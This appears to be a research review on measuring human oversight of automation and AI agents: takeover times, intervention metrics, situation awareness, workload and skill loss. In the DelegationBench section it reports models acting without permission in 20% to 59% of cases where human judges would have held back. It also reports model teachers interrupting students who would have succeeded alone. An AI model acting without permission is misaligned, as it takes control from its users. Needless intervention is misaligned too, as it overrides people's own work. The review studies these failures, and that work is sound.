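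Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash safely, but drivers who know they cannot be hurt may feel less urgency. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The drivers and situations also differed, so this does not establish that simulators slow people down, but it is a good reason not to use takeover times from simulators as limits for real roads. Comparisons between two designs in the same simulator are more reliable, because the simulator's faults affect both designs.

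### Attempts to standardise the measures

ISO published its report to help researchers design comparable experiments. It divides takeover performance into time, measured up to the driver's first significant intervention, and quality, which is how well the driver controls the car immediately afterwards. It also covers common measures, test scenarios and the choice between simulators and roads. It advises researchers to control for factors such as drivers' knowledge and previous experience of the system. But it sets no requirements, so researchers can follow it and still use different thresholds.

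Cao and colleagues tried to organise the terminology. They sorted measures of time into three stages (getting oriented, starting a manoeuvre and carrying it out) and measures of quality into five groups. They found that one paper used "reaction time" for the time until the driver started a manoeuvre, and another for the time until the driver's hands reached the wheel. Terms are inconsistent in other work too. In the tests of two real vehicles, "takeover time" means the interval between the driver taking over and the collision, which is closer to what Liang and colleagues would call the buffer.

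Another approach is to combine several measures into one score. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three examples: the Takeover Controllability rating, the Takeover Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index. Liang and colleagues, who counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, also want a combined score that includes drivers' comfort and workload. A single score makes designs easy to rank, but someone has to decide how to weigh comfort against safety margins, and a smooth ride could then offset a near miss.

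Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover, not only the average, and to record measures of takeover quality such as minimum time to collision. If researchers also published the steering and braking data, others could apply their own thresholds without waiting for the field to agree on one.

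## Handoffs between people and AI agents

Control can pass between a person and an AI agent in several ways. The person may stop the agent and take over, the agent may stop and ask for help, or the person may delegate work without knowing how the agent will do it. Driving researchers have mostly studied the car handing control back to the driver, and the stages they time in that handoff apply only partly to work with an agent.

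### A takeover, stage by stage

In an invented example, an agent is arranging a conference trip and has booked the hotel for the wrong week.

| Stage in a car | Counterpart with the agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The car requests a takeover | The agent asks a question, or the user notices the wrong dates | The agent may never ask |
| The driver looks at the road | The user opens the session and reads what the agent has done | The mistake may be an hour old |
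| The driver's hands reach the wheel | The user clicks pause | The agent may finish its current step first |
| The driver steers or brakes | The user changes the booking, or tells the agent to | The user can correct the agent without taking over |
| The car is steady in its lane | The trip is back on course | Other bookings may depend on the wrong dates |
| The time budget runs out | Free cancellation ends | Often there is no deadline, or nobody knows it |

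Most agents can pause, so how fast a person takes over matters less than it does in a car. A time budget is also hard to define, because usually nobody can calculate when an agent will reach a step it cannot handle, in the way engineers can calculate when a car will reach a broken-down lorry.

Pause buttons differ in what they do. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interrupting an agent from taking direct control of the website or workflow. They note that an interrupted agent might abort at once or finish its current step, and that users may need a safe way to undo recent actions. An agent that stops halfway through moving 400 files can leave them in a worse state than one that finishes. Researchers should therefore record both how soon the user clicks and what the agent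 does afterward.

The biggest difference from driving is that someone who takes over from an agent needs to know what it has already done. A driver needs to know where the car is and what is around it, but rarely what it did ten miles ago. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which concerns one model taking over from another, divides inherited work into fixed progress to preserve and open work to finish. If the agent has paid the conference fee but not saved the receipt, a person who starts again may pay twice.

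### Four measures of intervention

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines four measures of how people step in. An intervention is an unbroken run of actions by the person. For example, in a hotel booking that takes ten actions, the person intervenes twice if they take actions 4 and 5 to correct the dates and action 10 to pay, and the agent takes the rest.

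| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | Interventions ÷ all actions | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intervention intensity | Person's actions ÷ agent's actions | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Normalised position | Average of (action's place in the sequence ÷ total actions), over the person's actions | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ interventions | 1/2 = 50% |

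For a user with several tasks, researchers add up the counts before dividing, and calculate each position from the length of its own task.

The measures are easy to calculate from a log, but they can mislead. The average position of 0.63 falls in a stretch where the agent was working alone. The handback rate counts the payment as a failure to return control, although nothing was left to do. None of the four measures shows whether the person needed to step in or missed a moment when they should have.

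They also count only actions the person takes, so they miss a developer who changes the agent's course by typing "use the other library" without touching the code. This omission matters for skilled work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analysed 769 task records from 56 people who developed an AI model with the help of agents. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions and guided the work through judgement and feedback. Researchers studying such work should count corrective instructions as a separate kind of intervention.

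### How people took over from a web agent

Huq and colleagues had 20 people aged 20 to 30 each complete 20 web tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before carrying it out, and users could pause it or take over at any point.

On standard tasks, the agent took 7.1 actions on average and the person took 1.6. On tasks people chose themselves, the agent took 6.1 and the person 0.9. People stepped in to correct mistakes or free an agent stuck in a loop, to enforce preferences they often hadn't mentioned, and to deal with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus. As with interruptions of Claude Code, only some of these interventions are evidence that someone caught an error.

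The intensity figures, 21.6% for standard tasks and 16.1% for the others, are hard to interpret because Huq and colleagues define intensity as the person's actions divided by the agent's, but label these figures as the percentage of all actions that people took. In the hotel example, the first definition gives 43% and the second gives 30%. They also report 1,476 human actions over 400 tasks, or 3.7 per task, which is about three times what their averages imply.

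The researchers sorted users into four styles. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and regularly exchanged control with the agent. "Collaborative" users made brief, relatively early corrections and consistently gave control back. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. The styles are a useful description, but the researchers set the sorting method to produce four groups, and 20 people are too few to establish that there are four kinds of user. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records may leave out some of the worst failures.

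Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting that the user would do nothing. It caught 21.6% of the interventions, or 8 of 37. They also used a timing score that penalises false predictions more heavily the further they are from the actual intervention. This is more informative than accuracy, but it treats the user's timing as correct, so a model that perfectly predicted an inattentive user's interventions would get the top score.

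In a follow-up, an agent that asked for input only when a model predicted an intervention received ratings 36.8% higher than the original agent. The 16 raters included only four of the original participants, and people were not randomly assigned to the two agents.

People may supervise an agent poorly even when they have good controls. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Supervised agents avoided more of the tricks than agents working alone, but supervising narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load. Feng and colleagues compare such "watch modes" to supervised driving, where a driver can keep both hands on the wheel without paying attention.

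Users' ratings are even weaker evidence. In an experiment in *Task-State Governance* (2026), people rated their ability to stop and redirect an agent at 5.68 out of 7 when they had pause, edit and resume controls, and at 4.43 when they could only chat with it. But the experiment had them use the controls in every task, so it did not test whether they would choose to pause the agent when something went wrong.

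### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent can fail to ask for help it needs, or ask when it doesn't need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Agents generally discovered the gaps only once they had started work, and could then ask a simulated person questions.

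recall = gaps resolved by asking ÷ all gaps

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. The table gives results for database tasks, which an agent passed if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

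| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the method matters more than the scores. Recall and precision reveal different faults. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked about what was missing, while Gemini found many more gaps, but nearly two in three of its questions were needless. Ask-F1 obscures this difference by combining both faults into one score with equal weight, although a needless question may take a user ten seconds to answer and a missing one may waste a day's work. Every task had gaps, so the test does not show how often agents ask needless questions when nothing is missing.

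An agent may have all the facts and still need permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for permission from requests for information, using 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. For instance, if a user tells an agent to clean up generated files, it can reasonably move one to the bin but may need permission to delete it permanently.

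Ten models went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the three human judges would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. These error rates depend on who the judges are. All three were computer science students, and they all agreed on only 79 scenarios. Users may also disagree about whether an agent is too quick to act.

Pochampally also gave models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once, including that the models now had to come up with the action themselves. But a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do may badly overestimate how often it will check with its user.

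How useful a model's question is also depends on the user's reply. When a model stopped to ask, Pochampally answered "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted 97.5% of the time after simple requests for permission, but only a third of the time after questions about timing, since "yes" does not answer "now or on Monday?" Counting questions would miss this difference.

### Deciding what to delegate

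Accepting an AI's answer after reading it is a different decision from letting the AI act without review. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured both decisions in two trivia tournaments, in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems.

In one part of the game, any team member, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it, and interrupting with a wrong answer lost points. Before a question, a team could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting for the rest of that game. The players therefore had to decide whether to delegate to the AI before they knew its answer.

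Gor and colleagues compared each decision to mute with the choice that would have earned the most points. Only 9% came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Eight of the nine teams still gained from muting, and these teams captured 79% of the greatest possible gain. The 9% understates how well the players chose when to mute, because the best moment was calculated using knowledge of which questions the AI would later get wrong. A team usually has to see a few mistakes before it has a reason to mute. The points gained are a fairer measure because they reflect how many points teams lost through bad timing.

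In the other part, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AIs and then made a final choice. They were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of the opportunities to correct it.

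In this second part, teams could mute an AI and still see its suggestions. A player might sensibly distrust an AI's judgement about when to interrupt but value its knowledge, and a single measure of reliance would not separate the two. The same applies to a developer who reads an agent's suggestions but won't let it edit files. However, these players were experts who saw results quickly, so office workers may take longer to learn when to withdraw control.

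### Help that comes too early

An assistant can also step in while a person is still working. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of help from models and people. A small language model played a student solving brain teasers. A teacher saw its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

| | Model teachers | Human teachers |
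|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 94% | 74% |
| Average point of intervention (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded alone | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |

The 94% is less excessive than it looks, because the student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles. If teachers saw each puzzle equally often, the models helped with nearly all of those 24, compared with about 83% for people. The models intervened more readily, with more hits and more false alarms. When they could see the student's whole attempt and whether it was right, the models stopped interrupting successful attempts, while people still interrupted 40% of them, sometimes just to offer praise.

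Whether early help is bad depends on the user's goal. Someone fixing a spreadsheet before a meeting may want the answer immediately, while a trainee may be better off struggling for a while. In an experiment with a simulated student, 25.5% of the models' interventions across brain teasers, mathematics and code turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. But the interventions did not reliably help the student solve related problems afterwards. Because the student was simulated, the experiment cannot show how much real people would learn or how annoyed they would get.

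### Notes for whoever takes over

Good handoff notes should reduce the work of reconstructing what an agent has done. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent take over. The second agent received either the code alone or the code with a full log, a summary or a structured form. The table gives the results when the same model, Qwen, was used for both agents. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

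| What the successor received | Median events to finish | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Code and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Code and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Code and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

Notes saved successors a lot of effort but helped them solve only a few more tasks. The solve rates are also inflated, because at 61 of the handoff points the code already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Where work remained, successors of three different models solved 14% to 24% of tasks with the code alone and 24% to 28% with the most helpful notes.

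The full log saved the most effort here, but people would probably rank the formats differently. A typical starting prompt was 87,000 characters long with the log, which would take a person about an hour to read, and 9,800 characters long with the summary.

Notes also have to preserve the right details. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared structured notes with the most recent part of the transcript, cut to the same length. Its 739 invented tasks tested whether the successor respected earlier decisions and avoided repeating finished work, such as an address change. GPT-5.4 met an average of 92.8% of the requirements with notes and 89.7% with the transcript excerpt. But it met every requirement in only 52.1% of tasks with notes and 44.7% with the excerpt. This second measure matters more to a person who inherits an order that is correct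 except for a duplicate payment. The comparison somewhat favours notes, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that depended on earlier history.

### Recovery time and final quality

The nearest counterparts to takeover time and takeover quality are recovery time and final quality. Recovery time would run from when a person takes control until the work meets a standard fixed in advance, such as passing a set of tests with every planted error removed. Final quality would be the share of requirements the finished work meets, with serious failures listed separately.

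Measures of how well a person takes over an agent's work need a comparison with people who start from scratch. Suppose a report takes an hour to write from scratch. A person who takes over an agent's draft and finishes in 40 minutes has saved 20 minutes of their own time. If the draft is so tangled that they need 80 minutes, starting over would have been faster. Driving researchers never had to make this comparison, because a driver who takes over from an automated car can't discard what the car has done and start again.

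Researchers should also time how long people take to notice an error, because someone who notices it may not be able to repair it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that took over workflows already containing a mistake. Early detection and task completion followed different patterns as the takeover came later.

Unlike an average, a recovery curve still counts people who never recover. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, plotted one for agents. They interrupted web tasks partway through with a change to the request, then calculated:

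success within k actions = tasks completed within k actions of the interruption ÷ all tasks

When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30, so an agent that didn't recover quickly usually didn't recover at all. Counting actions can miss effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost exactly as many actions with the interruption as without it, but wrote about 44% more text. For people, the effort that an action count misses is reading, so their recovery should be measured in minutes.

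The evidence on recovery comes almost entirely from agents taking over from other agents or adapting to new instructions. Huq and colleagues timed people, who spent an average of 23.9 seconds acting on each standard task, but did not separate repairs from routine steps or record how long recovery took. None of these experiments compared people who took over an agent's unfinished work with people who started from scratch.

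## Situation awareness, workload and retained skill

Someone who takes over an agent's unfinished work will recover faster if they already know what it has done, have attention to spare and can still do the work themselves. Human factors researchers study these as situation awareness, mental workload and retained skill, and can measure all three before anything goes wrong.

### Freezing the task to ask what people know

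The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot might read the fuel gauge, realise that the fuel won't last the planned route, and predict that the aircraft will have to divert. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she explains in the conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), tests all three levels.

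Researchers first work out what an operator needs to know and write a bank of questions that covers it. They then pause a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask a random selection of the questions. The computer records the true values at each pause, and an expert observer supplies any answers that the computer cannot. A pilot's estimate of ground speed might count as right if it is within 10 miles per hour of the true value. Skipped questions count as wrong.

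Randomness stops people from preparing. If pilots know that every question will be about altitude, they will watch the altimeter and may neglect everything else to score better. Endsley also advises against freezing the simulation in the first three to five minutes, when people are still building a picture of the situation. The method needs a lot of data. In earlier work, 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough for each design tested.

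In the same volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapt the method to nuclear control rooms. They ask operators how 35 plant readings have changed recently, how they compare with normal and how they will change over the next few minutes. They score the answers with signal detection theory, where reporting a real change is a hit and reporting one that didn't happen is a false alarm, so an operator gets no credit for answering that everything is changing.

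### Losing track while the automation works

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether automation reduces awareness. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then the system failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they kept more control. People using the system still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the system's solution.

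Anyone who supervises an agent by reading its output may recognise every file name on the screen and still not understand the design.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, studied awareness and recovery from automation failures separately. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, using one of ten levels of automation. In two of the four trials, the automation stopped working three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the task three times to ask questions. The questions therefore couldn't affect anyone's recovery from a failure.

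The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their decisions but left the planning to them. Help with planning reduced that number. They let the most boxes through when they had no automation.

### Does a freeze measure awareness or memory?

Critics object that freezing a task disrupts it. Endsley tested this by having six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. The pilots knew there would be no freeze in a third of the missions, expected a freeze that never came in another third, and expected one and got it in the rest. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down and the number of times they were shot down did not differ significantly among the three conditions. But a study of six people could easily miss a moderate effect, and an experiment by McGowan and Banbury found that freezes made performance worse.

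De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, review this evidence and argue that SAGAT depends too heavily on memory. In one driving study they cite, people forgot some of what they had seen during the 14 seconds it took them to report it, but Endsley found no such decay over five or six minutes. Skilled people can also act on information they cannot put into words.

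A further objection is that people don't need to remember what they can look up. De Winter and colleagues describe a planning study in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or by data link. SAGAT scores were lower with the richer systems, apparently because those systems stored more of the information for people. Choosing a system by these scores would have favored the one that made people remember the most.

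De Winter and colleagues tested eye tracking as an alternative to pausing a task and asking people about its state. Eighty-six people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds, the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. The gaze score, the share of crossings during which a person looked at the right dial, correlated at 0.78 with the share of crossings they caught. The written answers were only weakly related to performance.

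This comparison favours eye tracking. People can hardly catch a crossing without looking at the dial, so the gaze score measures a step in the task. The questions were also about dial positions, which people had little reason to remember. In work that requires understanding, such as reviewing a program, a person can look at the right line without knowing what it does.

### Pausing a coding agent

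SAGAT is easy to adapt to AI agents because most of them can pause without harm. In this invented example, an agent is adding a password-reset page to a shop's website. After 12 minutes, a researcher pauses the agent, covers the screen and questions the developer.

| Level | Question | How to find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which of these 12 files has the agent changed? | The log of changes |
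| Understanding | Why did it change the login file? | Two engineers who have read the whole session |
| Understanding | Which requirement has it not yet met? | Tests written in advance |
| Foreseeing | What will it do next? | Ten separate continuations from the same point |

The last question needs several continuations because an agent may do something different each time. If it runs the tests in eight of ten continuations, "run the tests" is a good answer.

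Suppose the agent has changed four of the 12 files. The developer names three of those and two that the agent never touched, for a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. That gives a d′ of 1.35, so the developer has a fair idea of where the agent has been working. The score does not show whether the developer understands the changes, so researchers should report the three levels of situation awareness separately.

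*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) did something similar without the freeze. Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on an unfamiliar web application, then explained how they had worked and their final solution. Explanations given afterwards show what people understand by the end, but not whether they understood enough to intervene along the way.

Choosing when to pause is harder than in a cockpit, where the pilot is supposed to pay attention throughout. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Others prefer to look later. *Rasoi* (2026) tested a tool that diagrams how an agent has changed a program's structure. Developers rarely watched the diagram while they worked, and opened it mainly after big changes or when the code no longer matched what they thought had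 happened.

A developer who scores badly in the middle of a run may be planning to read everything at the end, so researchers should also ask the questions after the developer has reviewed the work but before they accept it. Someone who still can't explain why the login file changed is in a poor position to approve the work. Researchers should give this second test without warning in randomly selected sessions, because developers who expect it will prepare for it.

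Researchers can also usefully repeat some questions with the screen uncovered and time the answers, because forgetting the reason for a change does little harm if a developer can find it in ten seconds. *Situation awareness*, an online guide to these methods, describes another option in which researchers ask questions while the task continues. This disturbs people less but leaves time for fewer questions.

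### Rating workload

A person may understand what an agent is doing only through exhausting effort. The best-known measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. The table gives invented ratings for someone who writes one report from scratch and checks an assistant's draft of another.

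| Scale | What the person rates | Writing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 70 | 65 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed they felt | 60 | 40 |
| Performance | How well they did (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 20 | 50 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 75 | 50 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed they felt | 35 | 60 |
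| Average | | 45 | 45 |

The averages match, but checking took less effort and left the person more frustrated and less sure of the result. Researchers who report only the average would conclude that the assistant changed nothing.

In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so:

weighted workload = sum of (rating × times the person chose that scale) ÷ 15

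Many researchers skip this step and use the plain average, so readers should check which version a study used before comparing its scores with another study's.

Ratings also reflect how people feel that day. Gary Reid, a workload researcher with the US Air Force, describes someone who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday. The second session scored much higher for workload on a different rating scale, and the person had spent the weekend ill in bed. Reid points out that the higher score could be a measurement error or an accurate report that the task was harder for someone who felt ill.

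### Secondary tasks and spare capacity

Researchers can measure workload by giving people a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, instead of asking for their opinions. If people respond more slowly while checking an agent's work than while writing their own, checking probably leaves them less spare attention. The method works only if people put the main task first. Otherwise, a fast response to the tone may mean that they have stopped reading the agent's work.

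A second task can also create workload instead of measuring it. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people do an "n-back" task while a simulated car drove itself. A blue box moved around a screen, and people pressed a button when it was in the same place as a set number of steps earlier. The researchers could make the task harder by having people remember two steps back instead of one. The car then gave the driver seven seconds to take over.

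Across 466 takeovers, drivers with better situation awareness responded faster. Spare capacity, defined as a driver's ability minus the demands of the situation, mattered more than situation awareness for how well they took over. This supports measuring the two separately. But drivers rated both after each takeover, and a smooth takeover may well have led them to give higher ratings. The researchers also used eye movements, which are less prone to this bias.

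Checking an AI assistant's work may involve a low workload because the work is clear, or because the user isn't really checking it. Researchers can tell these apart by planting errors in the work and measuring how many of them users catch. If a new layout for displaying changes lowers workload and users catch as many errors as before, the layout has made checking easier.

### The effort of checking and the cost of waiting

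In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers rarely finished reviewing an agent's work in one pass, because every correction led to another review. One developer fixed a problem by hand because that was quicker than asking the agent. A researcher who times only the first review will miss much of the effort.

People look for ways to reduce this work. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* skimmed the code and compared it with the agent's summary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large set of changes. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who had followed the agent live reviewed how it had gathered its information for only 7% of its responses. These habits save effort, but low workload is not reassuring if the developer is only checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it.

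Waiting for an agent has drawbacks too. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. They couldn't tell how long a run would take, and one said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though this felt like wasted time and they mostly found its log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven also picked up their phone or opened social media, sometimes for longer than they meant to.

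Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat window in which users could think about the task and see decisions that the agent had made without asking. In a test with 16 people, users spent less time away from the task and felt less distracted when they had Sidecar, and some noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also rated their mental workload higher. The extra work included useful thought about the problem as well as the effort of interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and relating them to the main chat. A total workload score can't separate the two, so designers who only tried to minimise it might also remove the useful thought.

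Interruption researchers often measure resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and doing something useful. For agents, it would help to record both how long a finished or stuck agent waits for its user and how long the user then takes to work out what has happened. Someone who returns after 20 minutes and resumes in ten seconds has a different problem from someone who returns immediately but needs five minutes to catch up.

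### Taking the automation away

*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 regular users of coding agents, in which 12 were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code. To test whether people are losing a skill, researchers take the automation away and compare their performance with their earlier performance or with that of people who never had the automation.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The researchers had no record of how well the same pilots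 had flown years earlier, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But the results suggest that a test of physical control alone would miss the pilots' weaker skills.

Besides writing code without help, a comparable test for programmers should include finding a fault and explaining how the program works, because a person needs those two skills when an agent gets stuck.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

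*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some people solved problems with GPT-5, which already had the answers, available in a sidebar. Others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. They could skip problems without penalty, and wrong answers didn't affect their pay.

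| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak students with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The rule therefore excluded 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start to select people, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading experiment.

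How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But people chose how to use it, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without one, which suggests that they were unusually able or determined. The short test at the start found no significant differences, but it had only three easy fraction problems and so measured ability crudely.

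Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. The people without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, while many of those with AI had typed a request and copied the result. Those who copied missed some practice, and may also have been annoyed to lose the help or found the work tedious by comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

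### Missed learning and lost skill

People can also do badly without AI because they never learned the skill. In a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards, with no assistant, they averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The gap is large, but the trial tested what people learned in one sitting, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

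The best-known evidence of skill loss among experts comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

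This result is more worrying than a drop in quiz scores because these were experienced doctors treating real patients. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to have the AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The doctors may also have become less attentive when the AI was off, without losing the ability to recognise a growth. Retesting them on recorded examinations, with plenty of time and a reason to concentrate, would help distinguish these explanations.

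The main thing missing from this evidence is how long the drop in performance lasts. To separate a temporary after-effect from a lasting loss, researchers could test people before they start using an assistant, immediately after they lose it, and again a week later with no practice in between. If performance has recovered by then, the drop was probably due to mood or expectations. If it hasn't, they could give everyone an hour's practice. Experts who quickly return to their old level were out of practice, while those who don't have lost skill that is harder to recover. The comparison group has to take the same tests, because taking them is a form of practice.

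Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but the trial again concerns people who were still learning.

### When losing a skill matters

People have lost many skills without much harm, and most drivers with a satnav can get worse at reading maps with little consequence. People who do worse when tested without an AI may even get better results overall. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients before they have an AI, and afterwards in 34% with it but only 22% without it. If they use the AI in more than half of their examinations, they will find growths in more patients overall than before.

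That calculation assumes that the AI is available when it matters and that nobody needs the old skill to check its work. A developer who can no longer follow a program cannot judge whether an agent's changes to it are safe, even if the agent is always available. People who have to check an AI's work therefore need to put effort into keeping the skill while they use the AI, as Bainbridge argued about operators of automated systems.

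Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth learning because others depend on them. An adult can leave fractions to a calculator, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Junior programmers may likewise struggle to review code if they don't write it, since writing code is how programmers have traditionally learned to review it.

Employers therefore have to decide which skills their staff need without AI, and how soon they would need them if it failed. A lawyer can usually wait a day for an AI assistant to come back, but a doctor in the middle of an examination can't, and so needs regular practice without the AI. Pilots, similarly, must have made recent landings before they can carry passengers.

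## Turning the measures into a repeatable test

An employer could measure whether staff catch an AI assistant's mistakes by planting a few errors and counting how many they notice. To turn that measure into a benchmark that others can repeat and compare, researchers have to use fixed tasks with known faults, specify who takes part, and set the scoring rule before anyone starts. They also need to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

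Few existing measures meet all these conditions. For instance, driving researchers use different endpoints for takeover time, and laboratories that use NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery choose their own failure rates. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance less appropriate and six found no clear effect. The experiments used different tasks, people and formulas, so it is hard to tell whether the results differed because of the interventions or only because of the tests.

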